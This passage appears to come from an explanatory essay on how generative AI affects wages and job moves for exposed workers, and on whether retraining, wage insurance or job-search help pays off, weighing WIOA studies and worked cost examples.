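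In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved to other work took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software and data, or "customer success", which means helping clients get results from a product they have bought. Median pay rose by 7% to 13% with those moves.

Someone who moves from a call centre to another customer service job should be able to use most of the same skills, so lost skills probably don't explain the lower pay. Demand may have weakened for all customer service work at once, in which case workers who move to a similar job are still affected. Or people who had lost their jobs may have taken the first offer they got.

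The figures can't show which explanation is right, because they don't separate people who resigned from people who lost their jobs. Some workers may have accepted less pay to get away from night shifts. It would also help to know whether pay fell for people who stayed in call centres, since the cost of moving would then be smaller than it looks. The company builds its records from online CVs and professional profiles, so they probably miss many people who stopped working.

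Call-centre work may not be declining everywhere. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by J.C. Punongbayan, reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. That industry also includes IT and other business services, so it could grow even if its call centres shrank. A Filipino call-centre worker might then find a new job in the same industry, while a worker in a country without such growth might have to change industries.

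### The cost of staying

Pay can also fall for people who never leave their occupation. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared American occupations with different exposure to generative AI before and after ChatGPT's release. It covered only office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services. By 2025, median hourly wages in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9% relative to one at the 10th percentile. The study found no detectable change in employment.

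Pay declines were larger for new jobs. By 2026, the same difference in exposure lowered advertised pay by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8%. The starting-pay figure is less direct because the data company estimated many wages from job titles, locations and other information. All of these are relative changes after inflation, so some people in exposed occupations may still have had a pay rise.

These estimates help show when a move is worthwhile. Suppose Rosa still has her claims job but earns 5% less than she otherwise would, a loss of $3,000 a year. If she moved straight into loan processing, without a period of unemployment, she would lose $9,000 while catching up, so the move would pay for itself after three years. Moving to hotel reception would cost her $63,000, which would take 21 years to recover. While she still has her job, she should consider loan processing but turn down hotel reception.

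The comparison changes once she loses her job, because her old wage is no longer an option. Another claims job would pay her the starting wage for new hires. A 10.8% fall would take that wage from $30 to about $26.76, slightly less than the $27 she could earn in loan processing. A near move may therefore cost a displaced worker nothing extra, even though it would mean a pay cut for someone who still had the old job.

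Few people seem to be moving by choice. In Azar and colleagues' data, going from low to high exposure lowered the share of workers who moved directly to another job each year by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level. A move counts as direct if the worker started the next job within 90 days, even if it was in the same occupation. Workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to leave their jobs and stay out of work for a long time.

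Falling pay suggests that people stay for lack of better offers rather than because they like their jobs. Azar and colleagues also found that a 1% higher wage reduced departures by about 2.3% across the whole sample, but that this response weakened in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Employers in those occupations can now hold down pay with less risk of losing staff. A shortage of other jobs can therefore lower workers' pay as well as make it harder for them to move.

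Pay fell most in junior positions. The gap between low and high exposure was about 7.5% for junior staff and 3.2% for mid-level staff, with no clear effect for senior staff. Junior workers over 40 also had significant declines. People who change occupation often have to start again near the bottom, so an experienced worker who moves into another exposed occupation may enter at the level where pay has fallen most.

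## The case for retraining, premise by premise

Retraining is organised teaching meant to let a worker enter a different occupation. If Rosa could learn the skills of a better-paid occupation before she started there, she might avoid much of the loss that a forced move brings. The argument for retraining workers whose jobs are exposed to automation has five premises:

1. Many exposed workers must leave their work.
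2. Many of them can't move to other work unaided.
3. Training gives them skills that employers or clients recognise.
4. Those skills lead to less exposed work.
5. That work stays in demand long enough to repay the cost of the training.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true of the same people. If each premise held for 80% of trainees, independently of the others, training would work as intended for only 33% of them (0.8⁵). If a programme admitted only people who had to move and couldn't do it alone, the share would rise to 51% (0.8³).

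### Who has to leave exposed work

Most workers exposed to automation haven't had to leave their line of work so far. Many employees have kept their jobs while their tasks changed, and many freelancers still bid for the same kinds of work.

Studies also disagree about whether exposed workers are losing jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. Ahn and Carollo used the same national survey up to May 2026 and found the largest rise in the most exposed group. The difference may come from the later data or from how each pair of researchers grouped occupations. Brookings also cites Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, when ChatGPT was available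 only in December.

The clearest losses are among young people whom employers never hired, and retraining may not be what they need. In *No-Regrets Bets*, Fain (2026) reports that Rachel Lipson, a former adviser to the Biden administration, lists four possible reasons for weak entry-level hiring. Young people may lack the right skills or have trouble finding the employers who want them, there may be too few jobs, or young workers may cost more than employers expect them to produce. Teaching new skills mainly helps with the first problem. If 100 graduates compete for 80 jobs, training all of them still leaves 20 without one, unless the training leads employers to create more jobs.

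Supporters of retraining reply that waiting for certainty is a mistake. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* takes this view, and Lipson argues that better links between education and work would be worthwhile even without an AI shock. That is a good reason to develop and test courses now, since a good course takes years to build, but a weaker reason to enrol large numbers of people who still have jobs.

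### Who can't move unaided

Some workers exposed to AI could change jobs without much help. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) rate 356 occupations, covering about 96% of the American workforce, by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. They compare these ratings with each occupation's exposure to AI.

| Workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations | Millions |
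|---|---:|
| Above-median capacity to adapt | 26.5 |
| Below the median, but not in the low-capacity group | 4.5 |
| Low capacity | 6.1 |
| Total | 37.1 |

Of the workers in exposed jobs, 71% are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, compared with about half if capacity were unrelated to exposure. The share is higher because many exposed jobs employ people who are relatively well placed to change jobs. The low-capacity group has 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, who mostly do clerical and administrative work. According to a summary of *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), 86% of them are women.

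Exposure doesn't mean job loss, so the 6.1 million is not a forecast of how many people will need help. The index also measures occupations rather than individuals, so a secretary with large savings counts as having low capacity if most secretaries have little saved, while an indebted analyst may count as having high capacity. An analyst who could easily find a new job in a normal year might struggle if thousands of other analysts were looking at the same time.

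Low capacity also doesn't always mean that a worker needs training. Manning and colleagues give four reasons for low capacity: little savings, advanced age, few local jobs and a narrow set of skills. A course can widen someone's skills, but it can't create local jobs, and an unpaid course uses up savings. Older workers also have fewer years to benefit from training. A 61-year-old payroll clerk in a small town might gain more from income support than from a year of classes.

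### Skills that buyers recognise

Learning a skill helps a worker find a job only if employers or clients believe the worker has it. On Upwork, freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials (such as degrees, past jobs and portfolios) and reputations (such as ratings, badges and written feedback) now count for less in exposed work. Siddiq and Zhang estimate that the combined contribution of all three to predicting who wins contracts fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed work, relative to wholly unexposed work, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. Both changes were largest towards the end of the study period, which ran to March 2026.

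A fall of 7.8% leaves most of the value of these signals intact. But a new certificate may not help a freelancer stand out, since about 97% of the sample already listed some education. The decline also applies to exposed work, so it is a reason not to take another course in copywriting, but it is little evidence about a course in bookkeeping for building sites or any other field that language models have affected less.

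Freelancers who teach themselves have a harder time proving what they know. *Upskilling with Generative AI* surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them about how they learn. Many had moved from learning for long-term growth to "learning-as-survival", the paper's term for studying whatever might bring in work soon. A freelancer who practises a new skill on a paid job risks a bad review, and one who asks other freelancers for help may be asking competitors. AI lets freelancers practise in private, but then nobody else can vouch for the work.

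The researchers didn't test what the freelancers had learned, so some of these "invisible competencies" may be weaker than the freelancers think. Clients also have trouble judging these skills, and a formal course can solve this problem only if people who have the skill are much more likely to pass than people who don't. Suppose half of all applicants can do a job. If a course passes 90% of those who can and 60% of those who can't, an applicant with the certificate has a 60% chance of being able to do the job, compared with 50% for applicants in general. If the course passes only 10% of those who can't, the chance is 90%.

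Employers can't legally hire a nurse who has no licence, so training for licensed work may be more reliable than training for work where clients judge skill from a profile. The licence requirement also makes licensed work slower and more expensive to enter.

### Two studies of the same federal records

The United States funds most public job training through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which also pays for lighter help such as careers advice and job matching. Two groups of researchers have used WIOA records to study whether training leads people out of work exposed to automation, and they seem to disagree.

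*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took occupational training with similar people who only got help with their job search. It matches each trainee to someone who left the programme in the same year, had worked in the same broad occupational group with similar exposure to AI, and was similar in age, education, location and other respects. The comparison group is needed because people often enter training just after their earnings have dropped. Their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat without training, and a simple before-and-after comparison would credit that recovery to the course.

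The revised study covers 1.9 million periods of training from 2012 to 2024. For workers from highly exposed occupations, Hyman and colleagues estimate that training raised earnings by about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

The first version, from August 2025, gave a different account. It covered 1.6 million periods of training up to 2023 and put the average gain for exposed workers at $1,470 a quarter, about 25% less than for other trainees. It attributed the larger gains in later years to a shortage of workers, which may have made employers more willing to hire people with a new certificate. It also found that most trainees moved to occupations at least as exposed as their old ones.

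That last finding is compatible with the revised explanation. Suppose 60 out of 100 exposed trainees move to work that is just as exposed and gain $1,000 a quarter, while the other 40 move to less exposed work and gain $5,750. The average gain is $2,900, and the smaller group accounts for almost 80% of the total. Most trainees would still be in exposed work, though, so the average gain would be a poor measure of how many had left it.

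The first version's most quoted result was that trainees who aimed for exposed work gained 29% less. Hyman and colleagues got this figure by comparing the $1,039 gain for people who aimed for exposed occupations with the $1,470 gain for all trainees who came from exposed occupations. The second group includes many people who also aimed for exposed work. If half of them did, and they gained $1,039 each, the others must have gained about $1,900, and the penalty would be 45%. The true penalty depends on how much the groups overlap.

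Jacobs and Canedy (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* Using more than 23 million records of people who took part in WIOA programmes between 2017 and 2023, they found that participants rarely moved to work that was harder to automate. About 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Jacobs is affiliated with Google DeepMind, among other organisations.

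| | Hyman and colleagues, revised | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Those who took training | All participants, about 5% of whom took training |
| Years | 2012–2024 | 2017–2023 |
| What counts as exposed | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks |
| Main comparison | Similar people who only got job-search help | The same people before and after |
| Main result | Large gains, mostly from less exposed work | Higher pay, but few moves to less routine work |

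The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most people in the second study received no training and so resemble the comparison group in the first. Their failure to leave routine work shows what tends to happen without training, and it would support the case for retraining if trainees did better.

Trainees did somewhat better. About 39% of them moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks, such as data entry, and 29% to work with fewer routine manual tasks, compared with about 22% of participants who took no training. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight increase, although 39% is nearly twice 22%. But on average, trainees' work was about as routine as before, so the moves must have been small or offset by moves toward more routine work. Trainees were also younger and poorer than other participants, and may have been more determined to change careers, so training may not have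 caused the difference.

### Routine work and work exposed to AI

The studies also differ in which moves they count as an escape. When a customer service representative becomes a truck driver, Hyman and colleagues' study records a large fall in exposure, because a language model could do many of the tasks in the first job and very few in the second. But truck driving involves a lot of repetitive machine operation, so the move may not count as an escape from routine work.

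In Jacobs and Canedy's data, truck driving was the most common occupation after training, with 16.1% of trainees. Registered nurses made up 5.2%, licensed practical nurses 4.8% and medical assistants 3.1%. The most common occupation before training was customer service representative.

Conversely, a filing clerk who becomes a copywriter has moved to less routine work that a language model can do just as well. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that their measure would count this as a success. They chose it because computers had mainly replaced routine work during the years they studied, and AI had barely begun to affect employment. For someone choosing a course today, exposure to AI is the more relevant measure, though machines that drive or lift also matter.

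Hyman and colleagues' "AI retrainability" index is highest for occupations whose workers move to jobs that are better paid and more exposed to AI, so a high score doesn't mean that workers have escaped AI. In the first version, legal work scored highest, largely because of paralegals, who often became insurance claims clerks. Hyman and colleagues say a machine could presumably do that job.

### How far to trust the gains

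Missing records weaken both studies. Local workforce development boards decide whether to report participants' occupations, and many don't. Hyman and colleagues had complete occupation codes for only 22% of training periods in their first version, and their final sample was about 108,000. Jacobs and Canedy had codes from both before and after the programme for about 1.2% of their 23 million records, so they could check whether people changed occupation in fewer than 300,000. Jacobs and Canedy suspect that the boards and states with the best records also run the best programmes, which would make the results look too good.

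The revised study's gain of $2,900 a quarter, or $11,600 a year, is surprisingly large. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, which summarises a review by David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, puts the average gain in randomised trials at roughly $1,000 a year. These trials assign places by chance, so the people who train are no more motivated on average than those who don't. The review combines 56 American trials and also considers experiments from Europe.

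Part of the gap comes from what each figure measures. The trials average over everyone who was offered a place, including people who dropped out or never turned up. The first version of the WIOA study included only people with earnings in every quarter it covered, although adding the others barely changed the result. But a difference of more than ten to one probably also reflects differences in motivation, luck or local conditions that matching on age, education and occupation can't remove.

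Comparisons without randomisation can sometimes be accurate. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used tax records covering all American adults to predict what trainees would have earned without training, and checked their estimates against 37 randomised trials. The estimates were about as close to the truth as the trials. However, they had long work histories, while Hyman and colleagues had earnings for only three quarters before training. Applying the same method to the WIOA records would be a good way to find out how much of the $2,900 was caused by training.

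Rising gains don't necessarily mean that training has improved. Suppose trainees used to earn $9,000 a quarter and similar people without training earned $8,100. If the trainees now earn $10,000 and the others $7,100, the estimated gain has risen from $900 to $2,900, but half of the increase came from the others doing worse. There is some sign that outcomes did get worse, since the share of all participants in Jacobs and Canedy's study with a positive outcome fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023. But this can't be the whole explanation, because trainees' own earnings had also risen in the first version's data.

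Employers were unusually short of workers in 2022. Since then, hiring has slowed in many exposed occupations. If the shortage helped trainees get hired, a similar course may now lead to a smaller gain, even for people who choose less exposed work.

### How long the new work has to last

A course pays off only if its benefits last. Suppose a course raises a worker's earnings by *g* a year, the worker has *n* years left before retirement, and there is a chance *h* each year that demand for the new skill disappears. Ignoring interest, the expected total gain is

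g × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ] / h

According to Anthropic's summary, the average programme costs about $13,000 for each person offered a place. For a worker with 25 years left, these are the expected gains from an ordinary course that adds $1,000 a year and a very good one that adds $4,000:

| Yearly chance that demand disappears | Ordinary course | Very good course |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | $25,000 | $100,000 |
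| 5% | $14,500 | $57,800 |
| 10% | $9,300 | $37,100 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $19,900 |
| 30% | $3,300 | $13,300 |

At 5%, the ordinary course barely covers its cost, and at 10% it no longer does. The very good course would still be worthwhile at 30%, if it cost the same. The speed of technological change therefore matters most for ordinary courses, which most people would get in a rapid expansion.

Programming shows how a sensible field to retrain for can become exposed to automation. It paid well, employers wanted more programmers, and beginners didn't need a licence. WIOA has paid for courses in Python, a programming language. But language models turned out to be good at writing code. Software developers are now in Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group. On at least one large platform, freelancers who entered programming after ChatGPT's release found more competition for fewer jobs. Someone who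 began a two-year course in January 2022 would have finished just over a year after that release.

The training may still have had value. Upwork reported higher pay for established coders in mid-2025, and a person who understands code may be better at using AI to write it. But retrained workers usually start in junior jobs, where hiring and pay have fallen most, so students can gain little from a course even while experienced people in the same occupation do well.

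Yoder (2026) reports in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* that some office workers now choose teaching, health care and the skilled trades instead. Much of that work is harder for a language model to do, but it could lose some of its appeal if many people make the same choice and push down pay. A government that recommends one occupation to everybody makes this more likely.

Short studies can also make training look worse than it is. People often start a new occupation on low pay and then catch up, but Jacobs and Canedy followed participants for only a year after they left. In *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023), the benefits for some laid-off workers who went back to education may still have been growing when the data ended. Longer studies have a different drawback, because a study of ten years of earnings can only show how a course worked for people who took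 it at least ten years ago.

### Sector-based training

Sector-based programmes teach skills for a particular industry that needs workers and help trainees get jobs there. They have the best results of any kind of retraining in the randomised trials. Anthropic's summary describes their gains as several times the average, and Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* cites trials in which disadvantaged workers made large, lasting gains.

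These programmes address two weak points in the case for retraining. Employers help decide what to teach, so they are more likely to recognise the training, and the programmes target industries with vacancies, which are more likely to have room for the trainees. Chetty and colleagues found the largest gains in programmes that placed the most people in jobs in the target industry. The gains persisted after people left their first jobs there, which suggests that they did not depend only on a lucky first placement.

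Attempts to replicate successful programmes have often failed, according to Anthropic's summary, and Chetty and colleagues found that even a single programme can have very different effects in different places and years. A programme may depend on a good director, loyal local employers or an industry that happens to be growing. Many programmes also screen applicants, so their results may not apply to the people who find it hardest to move.

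The same researchers have a stake in how others use their work. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, and Anthropic sells AI that may displace workers. Anthropic's review nevertheless reaches a conclusion that isn't very convenient for the company: existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

WIOA's size supports that conclusion. According to Jacobs and Canedy, it provides training vouchers to about 200,000 people a year, at a total cost of around $500 million. At that rate, reaching the 6.1 million exposed workers in low-capacity occupations would take about 30 years, and training them all at $13,000 each would cost about $79 billion. Far fewer will lose their jobs in any one year, but the current system has little room for a sudden increase. Apprenticeships, which combine paid work with teaching,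 made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, they were among the kinds of training most often followed by a positive outcome, but apprentices gained mainly in pay and on average didn't move to less routine work.

### Information, wage insurance and training at work

Some people can already do another job but don't know to apply for it. Telling them is much cheaper than a course. J-PAL's *Reducing search barriers for job seekers* reports that programmes that help people see where and how to look for work often improve their chances of finding it. In Edinburgh, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) had job seekers use a search website every week for 12 weeks, and showed half of them occupations related to the ones they usually searched for. Those people considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly and had been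 out of work for a few months.

Such advice suits workers whose skills are close to what another occupation needs. It doesn't help someone who would need a licence. An occupation with similar skills may also be just as exposed, so a website could leave out highly exposed occupations, or at least show each one's exposure next to its pay.

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference between their old and new pay for a limited time. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* explains that most of the money displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job, and unemployment benefits stop once they find one. If Rosa went from $30 an hour to $21 in hotel reception, a scheme that paid half the difference for two years would replace about $16,500 of the $63,000 she would lose while her pay recovered.

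Wage insurance doesn't require anyone to predict which skills will stay in demand, which is a great advantage when technology is changing quickly. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that an American wage insurance scheme for workers affected by foreign trade may have raised both employment soon after job loss and total earnings in the long run. But people might take the first job they find because the insurance makes low pay more bearable. The insurance also pays nothing to people who can't find work.

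Employers can train workers before anyone loses a job. A survey cited by Hyman and colleagues found that firms adopting AI were retraining staff faster than changing the size of their workforce. An employee who learns at work keeps earning, and she has less need of a certificate because her employer already knows what she can do. If Jonas's company teaches him to check the claims software, he doesn't have to persuade a new employer to hire him.

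The company will teach what it needs, which may be how to use AI in work that is already exposed to automation. Jonas could become very good at checking one insurer's software and then struggle to find another job if the insurer no longer needed him. Training at work also excludes freelancers, unemployed people and graduates who were never hired. Governments could pay firms to teach skills that other employers also value, but firms would probably take some of that money for training they would have provided anyway.

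### A nearby specialisation or a new broad category

A programme could train workers for a nearby specialisation, which is cheaper and quicker to learn, or for a new broad category, which may be safer. Suppose Uma, an office clerk, can take a short course in supervising her office's AI system or train as a licensed practical nurse. The formula gives these results with invented figures:

| | Supervising AI | Nursing |
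|---|---:|---:|
| Cost, including lost pay | $500 | $25,000 |
| Gain per year | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Yearly chance that demand disappears | 40% | 5% |
| Net gain with 25 years left | $7,000 | $47,300 |
| Net gain with 5 years left | $6,400 | −$2,400 |

Nursing is a much better choice for Uma if she is 40, but the short course is better if she is 60. Jacobs and Canedy found a similar age difference in participants' outcomes, though not specifically among trainees. About 65% of people in their early twenties had a positive outcome, compared with 47% of those aged 60 to 64.

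The figures for nursing assume that Uma finishes the course, gets her licence and likes the work. If she has only a 50% chance of qualifying and pays the full cost either way, her expected net gain at 40 falls from $47,300 to about $11,100. That is still more than she would expect from the short course, but she would have a 50% chance of losing $25,000. With little in savings, she might reasonably refuse the risk unless the programme paid her living costs while she studied.

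Moving to a different broad category of occupation isn't valuable in itself. A clerk who becomes a copywriter has changed category but is still exposed to automation. A nursing assistant who becomes a registered nurse also changes category under the American classification, but she can use much of what she already knows. In the first version of the WIOA study, nursing assistants who trained tended to earn more without becoming more exposed, apparently because they had qualified as registered nurses.

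Programmes should therefore look for the closest occupation that is clearly less exposed and has employers who are hiring, whichever category it belongs to. Many clerks may have no such occupation close to their own, and then a longer course is worth considering if they have enough working years left. A short course can still be useful in the meantime. Uma could supervise the AI system for two years and study nursing in the evenings, so she would have an income while she trained and wouldn't depend on the new office job lasting.
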